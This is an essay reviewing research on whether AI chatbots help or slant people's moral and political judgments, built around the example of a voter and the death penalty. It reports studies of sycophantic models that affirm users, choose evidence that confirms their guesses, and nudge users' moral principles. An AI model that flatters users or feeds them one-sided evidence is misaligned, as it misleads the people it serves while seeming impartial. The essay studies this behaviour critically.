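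This doesn't prove that ordinary models are harmless in personal quarrels. The approving model in the live experiment behaved much like GPT-4o and GPT-5, and people who thought about their conflicts alone might have been less sure they were right than people who talked to it. Cheng and colleagues couldn't test this because they had no group that thought about their conflicts without a chatbot.

The studies also measure different outcomes. People may tell a researcher that they don't intend to apologise to a friend and then do so when they next meet, just as many ethicists who condemned eating meat still ate it. Within one experiment, the more sycophantic chatbot made people on each side more confident without moving their choices further apart. That extra confidence could still matter later, because someone who feels surer may be quicker to dismiss the next objection. An experiment that ends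 with a single choice would miss this.

A chatbot can also contribute more to a set task, where it gets a fairly neutral description of the problem and can supply a fact or do a calculation. Conlon and Schwardmann found more convergence in conversations where the chatbot stated more facts. In a quarrel, the chatbot gets only the user's side, not what the other person saw or meant. The user also has past conduct to defend, unlike someone dividing a contest prize between strangers. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may confirm people's views more on subjects tied to their identity.

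The voter's question combines the two. She could learn from a model about deterrence studies she hasn't read, as someone might in a set task. But her standing with her friends depends on her answer, so she is more like someone defending their part in a quarrel.

### An argumentative baseline

Maier and colleagues raise another objection, which applies to the 49% figure but not to the experiments on users. They note that the human replies came overwhelmingly from Reddit, where people are expected to argue. According to the preprint's source lists, Reddit users answered all but 39 of the 3,027 requests, and professional advice columnists answered those 39. A model might therefore look sycophantic compared with Reddit's most popular comments and still be no more agreeable than a friend.

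The human advisers in the donation experiment were gentle, openly challenging the other person in only 3% of conversations, and the model never did. But the human advisers affirmed the other person far less often than the model did, so the contrast between human and AI advice is smaller with a more ordinary human baseline but doesn't disappear. Cheng and colleagues also report that their result on the Reddit disputes held when paid online workers judged the disputes instead.

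Even a perfect human baseline would show only how models differ from people. Friends often agree out of politeness or loyalty, and the voter's friends agree with her about executions. An adviser as blunt as a stranger on Reddit might serve her better than one who behaves like a typical friend.

### Do people allow for the flattery?

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that a sycophantic adviser can still be informative because users correct for the sycophancy. If you know that a colleague always rates your work two points too high, you can subtract two points. A more flattering colleague would mislead you until you learned to subtract more. This would explain why the ordinary chatbot brought people's views closer together while the unusually sycophantic one did not. It also fits the finding that people who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less (0.26 standard deviations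 against 0.10), though regular users may differ in other ways.

The other experiments give reason to doubt that people correct for sycophancy on every subject, since people have no reason to discount a chatbot's agreement if they mistake it for fairness. Rathje and colleagues found that people saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. In Cheng and colleagues' live experiment, participants described the approving model as objective or unbiased about as often as the disapproving one (7% and 8% of written reflections).

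Perhaps people allow for flattery when they are unsure of the answer but accept it when they already feel certain. Someone who doesn't know how much to invest may wonder whether the chatbot is only being nice. The voter is confident that executions are wrong, so she will think a model's answer is correct when it matches her view. None of these experiments tested this explanation, but it resembles how a reader checks a table only when its result surprises her.

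A simpler laboratory task could show how true but one-sided evidence misleads people. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) had 557 people try to discover a hidden rule, with feedback from an ordinary chatbot or feedback chosen to confirm or disconfirm their current guess. In such tasks, a person with the wrong rule can see many examples that fit it and never see one that rules it out. Conlon and Schwardmann cite the study as evidence that AI use may heighten the tendency to look for confirmation. The voter would be in the same position if a model told her about four sound studies that found no deterrent effect and left out the four that found one.

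Repeated use might also have effects that a single conversation can't show. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues) reports five studies with 3,075 people, one lasting three weeks, and concludes that sycophantic AI changes how people approach their closest relationships. *LLMs as Oracles* analysed a separate long-running study in which people who used sycophantic or biased models asked more often for ready-made judgments and decisions. If talking to other people comes to feel like more trouble, the voter may have fewer conversations with anyone who would disagree with her. An experiment could find that each chat slightly moderated her view and still miss the loss of those conversations.

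### When moving closer makes a view worse

Suppose two people rate how acceptable the death penalty is from 0 to 10. One starts at 2 and the other at 8, and after talking to a model they move to 4 and 6. If the best-supported answer is 5, both have improved, from three points away to one. If it is 0, the first person has moved from two points away to four, and the second from eight to six. They are closer to each other, but on average they are as far from that answer as before.

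Conlon and Schwardmann could tell that people had become more accurate on the objective tasks because those tasks had an answer key, but their moral tasks had none. History also doesn't suggest that the truth about a moral question usually lies between the two sides. For example, an adviser who brought the views of Virginia's defenders and opponents of slavery closer together in 1832 would have made the opponents' judgment worse.

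*LLMs as Oracles* warns that if many people defer to the same few AI systems, their judgments could become more alike and the companies behind those systems could gain influence over their values. This could happen whether or not the models' views were sound.

The voter might become less opposed to executions because a model showed her a good study she had overlooked, or because it made a weak argument sound reasonable. Her rating would move by the same amount either way.

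## Does help with the reasoning remove the slant or serve it?

An AI assistant could help the voter by working out what a table of murder rates shows, telling her what supporters of the death penalty would say, or writing the best case for the view she already holds. Help with the table might make it harder for her to misread the evidence. Help with her case could make her as good at defending her view as someone who reasons far better.

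### Doing the calculation

Readers found the gun-control tables hard mainly because they had to turn counts into proportions. *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when someone else does that conversion for them. In two experiments, 1,978 UK residents saw either the skin cream problem or a table about German towns, some of which had relaxed their rules on Muslim prayer rooms. The columns counted the towns where support for Islamic extremism had risen or fallen. The researchers compared people who scored high and low on a scale of authoritarian and traditional views. They expected high scorers to welcome evidence that relaxed rules increased extremism, and low scorers to welcome evidence of a decrease.

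Everyone answered the same problem twice, with help the second time. In the first experiment, the help was a text that showed the arithmetic and the resulting percentages. In the second, the researchers added the percentages to the table, next to the counts.

| Prayer-room table | Congenial | Uncongenial | Slant (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the written explanation | 62% | 41% | 21 |
| With the written explanation | 66% | 54% | 11 |
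| Before percentages in the table | 65% | 39% | 26 |
| With percentages in the table | 75% | 68% | 8 |

These figures average the high and low scorers, and the slants are calculated from unrounded numbers. Gustafsson and colleagues say that the written explanation reduced the slant only slightly. In these figures the slant fell by roughly half, but only 165 people in that comparison saw the prayer-room table, and the researchers' test found no reliable change (P = 0.53). Putting percentages in the table cut the slant by more than two-thirds, a statistically significant change (P = 0.01).

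Since both kinds of help contained the percentages, the main difference was how much effort it took to find them. Gustafsson and colleagues suspect that many participants skipped the text. With percentages in the table, the high scorers' accuracy doubled from 31% to 62% on the uncongenial version and stayed at 64% on the congenial one. Nobody answered twice without help, so a second look may account for some of the improvement, but it's hard to see why that would have helped the high scorers only with the unwelcome result.

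Simplifying the numbers seems to reduce the slant less than adding percentages does. Gustafsson and colleagues describe a 2020 study in which Baker and others varied the difficulty of the tables. In one easy table, both rows added up to 30, so readers could compare the counts directly. People got more of the easy problems right, but the slant hardly shrank. Readers with easy numbers still have to choose which ones to compare, and they can stop at a comparison they like. Percentages mostly remove that choice. This fits Kunda's view that people believe what they want only as far as they can justify it.

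A picture can also make the reasoning easier. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, gave 1,000 US adults the gun-control or skin cream problem, either as a table or as two number lines of equal length. Green and red sections on each line showed what share of cities or patients had got better or worse, so readers could compare the shares by eye. With the lines, 56% chose the right answer, compared with 43% with the table. Yu and Opfer describe this in the abstract as "75 percent greater accuracy", but 75% is the rise in the odds of a right answer, and accuracy rose by 13 percentage points.

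The lines helped about as much when the result suited people's politics as when it didn't, so the slant remained. This is consistent with the result for percentages, because people given the lines still did little better than guessing, and their preferences could still decide many of the answers. In Gustafsson's second experiment, by contrast, 72% of answers were right once the table contained percentages.

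Yu and Opfer also tested whether the slant grew with numeracy. They found no significant increase when they used party and ideology to decide which results would suit each person (P = 0.23). In an unplanned analysis, they instead used each person's earlier opinion about the effect of gun control or the skin cream, and more numerate people did relatively better on results that matched their opinion (P < 0.001). This happened with the skin cream too, where people don't risk losing friends over their opinion, so group loyalty can't be the whole explanation.

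That result is also hard to interpret as bias. Overall, people did no better on gun-control results that matched their prior opinion (50% right) than on results that contradicted it (52%). When the right answer was that crime or rashes had decreased, more numerate people were less likely to choose it. Perhaps less numerate participants tended to choose "decrease", the first option, whatever the data showed.

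None of these experiments tested an AI system; all used aids that the researchers had prepared. An assistant could calculate the percentages just as well, but a user has to ask for them, whereas the researchers gave their aids to everyone. Suppose an assistant never makes a mistake, and the voter sees a series of tables that, like Kahan's, mislead at first glance. If she asks about every table, she is always right. If she asks only when her first impression is unwelcome, she is right whenever the correct answer suits her and wrong whenever it doesn't. Her slant is then 100 points, the largest possible, although the assistant made no mistakes.

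### Arguing the other side

An assistant that raises objections unasked could reach the voter even when she doesn't suspect a mistake. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) tested how often such objections change a moral verdict. In the study, 56 students and 74 people aged 65 to 83 judged the Switch case and a version of the Push case. After each verdict, participants watched a recording of ChatGPT writing an argument against it, read the argument aloud, and judged the case again. 32% reversed their verdict in the Switch case and 37% in the Push case.

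The researchers had expected fewer reversals in the Push case because, as Haidt argued, reasons rarely shift a verdict that rests on a strong feeling. They found no significant difference. But they didn't test arguments written by people, so they can't say whether ChatGPT was unusually persuasive. They also didn't have anyone judge the cases twice without reading an argument, so they can't rule out that some people changed their answer simply because they were asked again.

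Older adults who reversed their verdict on the Push case had scored lower on nine of ten tests of cognitive ability than those who didn't. The scores didn't predict reversals among the students, or among older adults in the Switch case. If better reasoners do resist more, it may be because they notice a weakness in the argument or because they are better at explaining away a good one. Tamura and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't distinguish a sensible change of mind from undue persuasion.

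ChatGPT argued against whichever side each person had taken. If 65 people in 100 approve of diverting the boxcar, 35 disapprove, and a third of each side changes its mind, 55 will approve afterwards. That leaves ten more people with the wrong verdict if approval is right, and ten fewer if disapproval is right. The share of people who change their minds is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the arguments made their verdicts more accurate.

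In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether users would adopt the moral principle of a model that always argued from it. One model judged acts by moral rules, such as a rule against harming people, and the other by their overall results. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the models before judging it, and two weeks after that they judged all 20 alone again.

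In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act brought a better result overall, and in the other ten it did not. The researchers used a standard method that turns the answers into two scores:

Outcome score = r₂ − r₁

Rule score = r₁ / (1 − outcome score)

Here r₁ is the share of harmful acts a person rejects when the act brings a better result, and r₂ is the share she rejects when it doesn't. Someone who rejects 50% of the first kind and 80% of the second has an outcome score of 0.3 and a rule score of about 0.71. Someone who cares only about results rejects none of the first kind and all of the second. Her outcome score is 1, and her rule score would require dividing by zero, so the researchers left out the few people who answered this way.

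Users moved towards the principle their model argued for. Immediately after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on the rule score and 0.98 on the outcome score. Two weeks later the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues take the lasting gaps as evidence that people had absorbed the arguments and weren't just going along with the model, although some may have remembered their earlier answers to the same dilemmas.

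The change lasted, but it may not have been an improvement. When a harmful act would bring a better result, the two models tended toward opposite verdicts. If such a case has a right answer, at least one model moved its users away from it.

In a second experiment, 274 Americans judged the dilemmas either alone or after talking to one of the models, and then gave their views on 11 proposed policies that the models hadn't been set up to discuss. The rule-based model raised people's rule scores, and people with higher rule scores were less willing to vote for any of the policies. These included abortion rights, gun restrictions and the death penalty, so the effect didn't favour one party. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who think in terms of rules worry more about the harm a new law might do than about the harm of leaving things as they are. That resembles the omission bias found in the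 models. By this account, a rule-based model could make the voter more reluctant to abolish executions, because abolition would change the existing law.

Lyu and colleagues didn't examine whether some people moved further than others, so the experiments can't show whether good reasoners were harder to influence.

### Asking for evidence that fits

The voter might instead ask an assistant for studies showing that executions don't deter murder. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* explains why a one-sided list of real studies can mislead even someone with no preferred answer.

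Participants in its rule-guessing experiment started with the sequence 2-4-6. In each of three rounds, they guessed the rule, said how confident they were, and received another sequence from a chatbot. The rule was that all the numbers were even. If a participant guessed that the numbers go up by two and then saw 8-10-12, she had a true example of the rule, but it fit her guess too. To see her mistake, she needed a sequence like 2-8-14, which fits only the real rule.

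| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary behaviour | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The ordinary chatbot's results were close to those of the one told to confirm people's guesses. Most people who saw random even numbers still failed to find the rule, but they rightly became much less sure of their guesses. In another group, where the chatbot praised participants but had no instructions about which sequences to choose, 11.8% found the rule. The choice of examples may therefore have done more harm than flattery did.

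Batista and Griffiths explain the result with an imaginary user who follows Bayes' rule perfectly but assumes that the chatbot's examples are a fair sample. If the chatbot generates each example from the user's own guess, then on average:

E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

In this equation, h is a possible rule, d₀ is what the user knew at the start, and d₁ is the new example. E is the average over the guesses users might make and the examples they might then receive. Across many users, the average belief in each rule does not change, so as a group they get no closer to the truth.

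Individual users nevertheless become more confident. Suppose a user gives her guess a 60% chance of being right, and she thinks each example that fits it is three times as likely if she is right as if she is wrong. After one example she is 82% sure, and after two she is 93% sure. But the chatbot would have chosen examples like these whatever the real rule was, so they are not evidence about the rule. Better arithmetic wouldn't help her, because she needs to know how the chatbot chose the examples.

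Batista and Griffiths used a low-stakes number puzzle, and they don't know whether people would respond the same way about deeply held political beliefs. In the group that saw random numbers, 16% left before giving a final confidence rating, the most of any group, which could have affected the size of the drop. Still, the voter's request for studies on one side would have the same flaw, because the assistant could find some whether or not executions deter murder.

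### Whose side the assistant seems to be on

People can also reject an assistant's evidence because they think the assistant supports the other party. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) studied 2,144 Americans who each held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each participant had a short conversation with ChatGPT, which the researchers had told to argue for the economists' view without making anything up.

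Beforehand, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party. One version of this warning added a true statement about Sam Altman, the head of the company that makes ChatGPT. Republicans read that he had donated to many Democrats, and Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund.

Without a warning, the conversation lowered people's agreement with the mistaken belief by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the stronger warning, it lowered agreement by 0.86 points, which made it 28% less persuasive (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The share of people who abandoned the belief entirely was 34% without a warning and 22% with the stronger one. A general warning that AI systems can be biased, which named no party, had no detectable effect.

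Doubting a biased source can be sensible, especially for someone who can't check every claim. But ChatGPT had the same instructions in every group, so if the economists are right, the warning made people miss some good corrections. The warning also made them write more and argue back more, as people do when defending a position. The voter's friends could have the same effect on her by truthfully telling her about one donation by the head of an AI company.

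### Can skilled users steer an assistant better?

A knowledgeable user might be better at getting the answers she wants, because she knows which studies to ask about and which criticisms are likely to succeed. But she also knows how to ask for the best evidence against her view. The experiments described so far don't test which she does more often, because none measured users' reasoning ability and checked whether better reasoners pulled an assistant further towards the answers they wanted.

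The closest evidence comes from DiGiuseppe and Robison, who found no sign that the warning's effect depended on how much people said they knew about the topic. But people are poor judges of their own knowledge, and resisting an assistant's argument is a different skill from getting the assistant to argue your side.

Conlon and Schwardmann also measured how far their chatbots favoured the user's side in reply to a standard opening message. In that first reply, the ordinary chatbot was 23 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning, compared with 29 over the whole conversation. For the extra-sycophantic chatbot, the gap was 66 points in the first reply and 59 overall. Most of the tilt therefore appeared as soon as the user stated a leaning, which takes no skill. However, most of the tasks concerned topics such as savings and taxes, so participants had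 little reason to argue for a particular answer. The greater convergence among regular AI users doesn't settle the question either, because people who use AI every week don't necessarily reason well.

A skilled voter could reach a slanted conclusion even if her assistant weren't sycophantic. She could ask about weaknesses only in the studies she dislikes and get an accurate answer every time.

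## What would count as a better moral judgment?

Suppose the voter spends an hour with a language model and comes away thinking that the state may execute some murderers after all. No one can check her conclusion against a known answer, so whether her judgment has improved depends on what "better" means. Philosophers have offered at least four standards. A judgment might be better because it fits with the rest of what she believes, because irrelevant influences affect it less, because informed and impartial people would agree with it, or because she reached it by a method that would have exposed past moral errors.

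### Making principles and verdicts fit

In 1971 the philosopher John Rawls described a method called reflective equilibrium, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* ranks as the dominant one in moral and political philosophy. A person starts with her considered judgments, which are those she holds with confidence, knowing the relevant facts, when she isn't frightened or upset and doesn't stand to gain or lose. She then looks for principles that would account for them. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, she weighs the arguments and changes whichever she finds less convincing, and she continues until they agree.

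Suppose the voter opposes executions because she thinks the state must never deliberately kill anyone. She also thinks a police marksman may shoot a gunman who is about to kill a hostage. These views conflict, so she has to revise one of them. She could narrow her principle to say that the state must never kill a person who is no longer a threat. Or she could say that the state may kill when nothing else will save innocent lives. Both principles allow the marksman to fire, but the first rules out executing a prisoner, while the second might allow it if executions deter murder.

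Knight gives the best reason for using this method in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*. Nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, so any justification has to appeal to human judgment somewhere. Reflective equilibrium at least lets people test their other judgments against the ones they are surest of. Frederick Douglass did something similar when he used the slaveholders' own laws against them.

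A consistent bigot can reach reflective equilibrium. Someone unshakeably committed to killing at random could adjust all their other beliefs to fit. Defenders of the method compare this person to a scientist so committed to creationism that sound procedure can't help. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon grants that a person can search for equilibrium conscientiously and still not be justified in the principles she ends up with. That seems right, so coherence alone isn't enough to justify a moral judgment.

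A skilled reasoner who wants to keep a verdict can nearly always find a principle to adjust instead. Norman Daniels, who developed Rawls's method, proposed a partial safeguard. A background theory adds support to a principle only if the theory rests on something other than the verdicts the principle already fits. If the voter decides that governments have no authority to do anything irreversible, and her only reason is that this would rule out executions, she has just restated her verdict. The theory would add some support if she had reached it by thinking about war or the environment. The safeguard depends on her being honest about why she believes the theory, and a rationalizer may not know.

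Rawls also accepted that the moral judgments a person reaches may depend on where she starts and on the course her reflection takes. This dependence matters more when an AI model determines which arguments she sees first.

### Removing irrelevant influences

When Rawls set aside people who are upset or have something to gain, he was already relying on another idea, that a judgment improves when causes unrelated to its truth stop influencing it. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is sometimes right, but it is no use for finding out the temperature. Dana, who kept the newspaper seller's $20 bill, would have approved of keeping it whether or not that was wrong, so her approval isn't evidence either way.

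Ellis and Schwitzgebel add a social drawback of rationalization in their commentary on *Rationalization is rational* (Cushman, 2020). If someone believes a conclusion because of a reason she has given, other people can change her mind by showing that the conclusion is false, the reason is false, or the reason doesn't support the conclusion. But if self-interest actually sustains her belief, these arguments won't change her mind, because they don't address the cause she left out.

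This standard doesn't require knowing the right answers, but it does require a list of irrelevant causes, and drawing up that list can take moral judgment. The philosopher Peter Singer has argued that people recoil from pushing a man to his death, but not from diverting a trolley towards him, because our ancestors could kill by pushing and had no trolleys. He sees no moral importance in how long ago a way of killing became possible. Someone who trusts the recoil can agree with him on that point but reply that the recoil responds to something else, such as using a man's body as a tool. To decide whether the recoil is a distortion, they would have to settle whether that difference between the cases matters morally, which was their original disagreement.

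Grief raises a similar problem. The mother of a murdered child isn't impartial about the death penalty, but her grief may make her aware of something about the crime that a calm stranger misses. Cases like Dana's are easier because almost everyone agrees that her gain is irrelevant to whether she may keep the money.

Removing one bias can also make a judgment worse. Weinberg and Weinberg, in another commentary on Cushman's article, point out that an investor who is both overconfident and too afraid of losses may invest more sensibly than one with only one of these faults. Suppose anger about a notorious murder makes the voter 20 points more favourable to executions, and her friends' approval makes her 20 points less favourable. The two biases cancel out, so if a model calmed only her anger, she would end up 20 points less favourable than her unbiased view. We can therefore know that a judgment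 has one fewer bias without knowing whether it is closer to the truth.

### What informed and impartial people would agree on

In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, can vividly imagine how the act affects everyone, has no stake or favourites, and is calm, consistent and otherwise a normal human being. In the 1990s Michael Smith defended a related view, that the right act is the one we would all want done in the circumstances if we were fully rational, which includes being fully informed and having desires that fit together. He thought fully rational people would converge, and saw the agreement that moral argument has already produced, for example on slavery, as a reason for optimism.

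Both accounts explain why learning more and caring less about one's own side seem like improvements. Nobody can consult an ideal observer, but we can ask whether well-informed people with different interests agree. How much their agreement is worth depends on how they came to it. Suppose a question has a right answer, two answers seem equally likely beforehand, and five judges each have a 70% chance of being right, independently of one another. If all five agree, the chance that they are right is:

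0.7⁵ / (0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵) ≈ 0.99

If the five always answer alike because they learned from the same teacher, their agreement is no more evidence than one opinion, and the chance that they are right stays at 70%. If they answer independently but each has only a 40% chance of being right, as could happen in a society that teaches a mistake, unanimity lowers the chance to about 12%. Language models trained on much the same text are probably more like judges who shared a teacher than judges who answer independently.

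The judges might also never agree. Two observers who know everything about a murder and have no stake in the outcome could still disagree, one thinking that the murderer deserves to die and the other that nobody does. Nothing on Firth's list clearly rules this out. Adding sound moral views to the list would settle the matter, but the account would then define a right act using the idea it was supposed to explain. Smith accepted that if fully rational people would not converge, there would be no moral facts of the kind he had described.

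### Would it have exposed the errors of the past?

Around 1785 the English philosopher and legal reformer Jeremy Bentham wrote an essay on sex between men, which was then punishable by hanging in England. He asked what harm it did, considered the claims that it weakened the men, reduced the population and led them to neglect women, and found that none justified the penalty. He thought much of the hostility came from disgust. He wrote that he had spent years looking for a sufficient reason for such severity and had found none. He never published the essay, and the full text appeared only in 1978. Parliament kept the death penalty for sodomy until 1861, and sex between men remained a crime in England and Wales until 1967. Immanuel Kant, one of the most skilled reasoners of his time, still condemned such acts as unnatural in 1797.

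Cases like this suggest comparing methods of moral reasoning by whether they would have led people to condemn slavery, or to stop persecuting homosexuals, before most of their neighbours did. Bentham's habit of asking who is harmed does well on this test. But a fair test would also count false alarms. If a method would have led people to condemn nine in ten of the practices we now think wrong, and also nine in ten of those we now think harmless, its success with slavery is no evidence that the method is reliable. Philosophers also already know the answers to these old questions, so if they adjust a theory until it condemns slavery, they can't count that as evidence for the theory.

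Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, explains why such a record would be worth having. Almost every past society committed terrible wrongs, and Williams suspects that many of the people responsible sincerely thought they were doing right. The Romans, for example, congratulated themselves on having given up human sacrifice while they crucified people and kept slaves. We have no special reason to think that ours is the first generation to get everything right.

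Williams also has an argument that doesn't rely on history. Suppose we are 95% confident on each of 15 separate issues, such as abortion, prisons and world poverty, that our society isn't making a catastrophic mistake. If the issues are independent, the chance that we are right about all of them is:

0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46

So there is a 54% chance that we are badly wrong about something. Williams thinks this figure is too low, partly because some of the possible mistakes exclude each other, such as punishing criminals too harshly and too leniently. If all 15 excluded each other, the chance of a mistake would rise to 75%. But mistakes can also share a cause, such as ignoring everyone outside a certain group, and this would lower the chance. In the extreme case it would fall to 5%, but if we were wrong about one, we would be wrong about all 15.

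The argument also exposes the weakness of using past cases as a standard. We score earlier methods by our present views, and if Williams is right, some of those views are probably mistaken. The best reply is to use only the cases we are surest of, since someone unsure about abortion can still be sure about slavery. It also helps that many defences of past wrongs relied on factual claims. People can check whether tolerating sex between men shrinks a population, whatever their moral views.

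Williams recommends faster intellectual progress and institutions that can change course, but doesn't propose testing methods on past cases. The example of what to avoid is a constitutional amendment that Congress passed in 1861, which would have barred the federal government from ever abolishing slavery if the states had ratified it. The ability to change course doesn't clearly favour the voter's original view, because mistakes in either direction could be irreversible. No later reform can help a prisoner whom the state has already executed, but if executions prevent murders, abolishing them also leads to deaths that nobody can undo.

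### Sharing standards without agreeing about truth

Moral realists think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Anti-realists deny this. Some of them think that moral claims express attitudes, and others that moral truth depends on what people would accept after reflection. Many people on both sides could use the same standards for different reasons:

| Standard | A realist's reason | An anti-realist's reason |
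|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Contradictory verdicts can't both be true | Nobody can live by commitments that conflict |
| Fewer irrelevant influences | They push people to the same verdict whatever the truth is | They leave people with attitudes they would disown if they knew the cause |
| Agreement among informed, impartial people | It is evidence of the truth | It may be all that being right amounts to |
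| Success on past cases | It shows which methods detect real wrongs | It shows which methods lead to values we still hold after reflection |

Rawls said that reflective equilibrium could be regarded as "a kind of psychology" that presupposes no objective moral truths, while other philosophers use the same method as evidence of such truths. Even if a bigot's moral views are consistent, a realist can say that he is mistaken, but some anti-realists can say only that the rest of us have good reason to oppose him.

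Williams's argument assumes realism, because a whole society can't be wrong if its own opinions determine what is right. But an anti-realist who thinks morality depends on what people would accept after much more reflection could agree with most of the argument, since no society has finished reflecting.

### When the reasons come afterwards

None of these standards requires a person to have her reasons before she reaches her verdict. Cushman goes further and argues that making up reasons afterwards is often useful. He starts with actions. Instinct, habit and social custom make people do things without any reasoning, and because evolution, experience and culture have shaped these influences, the actions are often sensible. By asking what beliefs and desires would have made an action reasonable, and then adopting them, a person can learn something that her reasoning didn't previously know.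 Cushman describes the inference with a version of Bayes' rule:

P(d, b | a) ∝ P(a | d, b) · P(d, b)

Here a is the action, d and b are the desires and beliefs that might explain it, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose a woman who knows nothing about snakes jumps back from one. The beliefs that snakes bite and that snakes fire crossbows would explain her jump equally well, so P(a | d, b) is the same for both. But she already knows that animals can't use crossbows, so P(d, b) is higher for the belief that snakes bite. That belief didn't make her jump, which is why Cushman calls it a "useful fiction", but it is true and will help her the next time she meets a snake.

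He treats reflective equilibrium as another example, because it turns feelings about particular cases into general principles. If he is right, a voter who feels that an execution is wrong and only then works out why may be discovering what her feeling responds to.

The best support comes from a commentary by De Neys. In one problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In experiments with problems like this, good reasoners often gave the right answer at once but couldn't explain it until they had time to think. Anyone can check the explanation, so it doesn't matter that it came after the answer.

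Cushman's own examples are less secure. He describes Fijian women who avoid certain seafood during pregnancy because custom forbids it, and suggests that a woman could infer from her own behaviour that the food is dangerous. Dahl and Waltzer reply that most of the mothers already believed this when researchers interviewed them. In one experiment he cites, researchers tricked people into thinking they had chosen one holiday destination over another. They then rated the destination they thought they had chosen higher, but by less than a tenth of a point on a six-point scale. Cushman answers that the supposed choices were random, so there was little to learn from them.

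Other critics doubt that people rationalize to learn. Altay and Mercier argue that people do it to protect their reputations, and cite evidence that they rationalize less when they act in private. Stanford, Thomas and Sarnecka argue that rationalization sometimes leads to more useful decisions by making beliefs less accurate. Graham points out that whole groups rationalize too, as when white Americans justified slavery and the killing of Native Americans by appealing to their nation's destiny, the kind of story that can hold a group together without being true.

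In his reply, Cushman separates rationalization that improves a person's reasoning from the self-serving kind, and leaves open whether the same mental process produces both. He also concedes that "what is fit for nature may be unfit for ethics". This matters for moral judgment because a practice can succeed and still be wrong. A fear of heights has saved lives for millions of years, but slavery also spread, lasted and enriched those who practised it. Weinberg and Weinberg add that habits become reliable where people get frequent feedback, as drivers do. Voters get almost no feedback on whether it is right for the state to kill.

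So she isn't at fault just for finding her reasons after her verdict, but she would be if she kept the verdict after those reasons had failed and she had no others.

### Failing by one's own standard

People who disagree about everything so far can still accept that a judgment is defective by its holder's own standard if it depends on a feature she agrees is irrelevant. Nearly all the students in the lifeboat study said that race should not matter, yet liberals were more willing to sacrifice Chip than Tyrone. If changing the name would change a student's verdict, her own principles don't support at least one of the two verdicts. We can say this without knowing whether throwing a dying man overboard is ever right, or whether moral claims can be true at all.

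The claim is limited. It doesn't apply to an open racist, who says that the victim's race does matter. A judge who gives Black defendants longer sentences than white ones could remove the defect by making everyone's sentences equally long, which might be worse. And a skilled reasoner who finds that a feature influenced her verdict can decide that it was relevant after all. Her opinion about what is relevant therefore counts for more if she gives it before she knows which of her verdicts it would undermine.

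The voter would surely agree that her friends' approval has no bearing on whether the state may execute a murderer. With different friends she might have reached a different view, but that alone doesn't show a defect in her judgment, because they would also have given her different facts and arguments. Her judgment fails her own standard only if it depends on the approval itself, and even then executions could be wrong.

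## Which tests could tell improvement from skilled rationalization?

To find out whether the voter's verdict depends on her friends' approval, researchers would have to change only that approval. They can't do that, but they can change who benefits in a moral question, or take away a reason she has given, and see whether her verdict changes. These tests catch some rationalizers, though a clever person or a well-trained model can usually pass them without judging any better.

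### Changing who benefits

A swap test can measure the slant in a moral verdict as a difference in approval:

Slant = P(approve | our side benefits) − P(approve | their side benefits)

Suppose a governor breaks a purchasing law to get medical supplies sooner. If 60% of people excuse a governor from their own party and 40% excuse one from the other party, the slant is 20 percentage points.

People who see both versions can spot the test and make their answers match. Researchers therefore usually show each person only one, which lets them measure a group's average slant but not any individual's. A language model given each version in a new conversation has no memory of the other, so researchers can test the same model on both.

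Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, did this with 1,000 quarrels from a Reddit forum. Each quarrel had two versions, one from the person Reddit users had cleared and one told from the opposing side. The model had to say in one word whether the narrator was at fault, and it failed if it cleared both narrators. DeepSeek's model failed on 43% of pairs through its public chat interface and on 82.3% through the programming interface that developers use. Most of the study's other comparisons leaned the opposite way, towards more sycophancy in the public version, so the voter should want results for the product she uses. The one-word format also left no room to answer that neither person was at fault, so some failures may reflect leniency towards everybody.

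A test that asks only one question can miss a slant that develops later. *Sweet Talkers* (2026), a study of romantic advice, found a modest gap between the two sides' versions in the first reply and a wider one in the follow-ups.

It is also hard to keep everything else equal. *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026) comes close by keeping the meaning of a sentence the same and changing only details such as "I" to "they" or the person's gender. This is harder with longer stories. Some of the changes in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) had the narrator admit to a pattern of bad behaviour or claim to be a victim. The paper acknowledges that a model that changes its verdict after such an admission may be responding sensibly to new information.

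Some changes of verdict are only noise. Oh and Demberg found that relabelling the options could alter models' choices, so a fair swap test should also measure how often verdicts change when only the labels change. Random changes in both directions cancel out in the measure of slant, but they inflate a simple count of changed verdicts.

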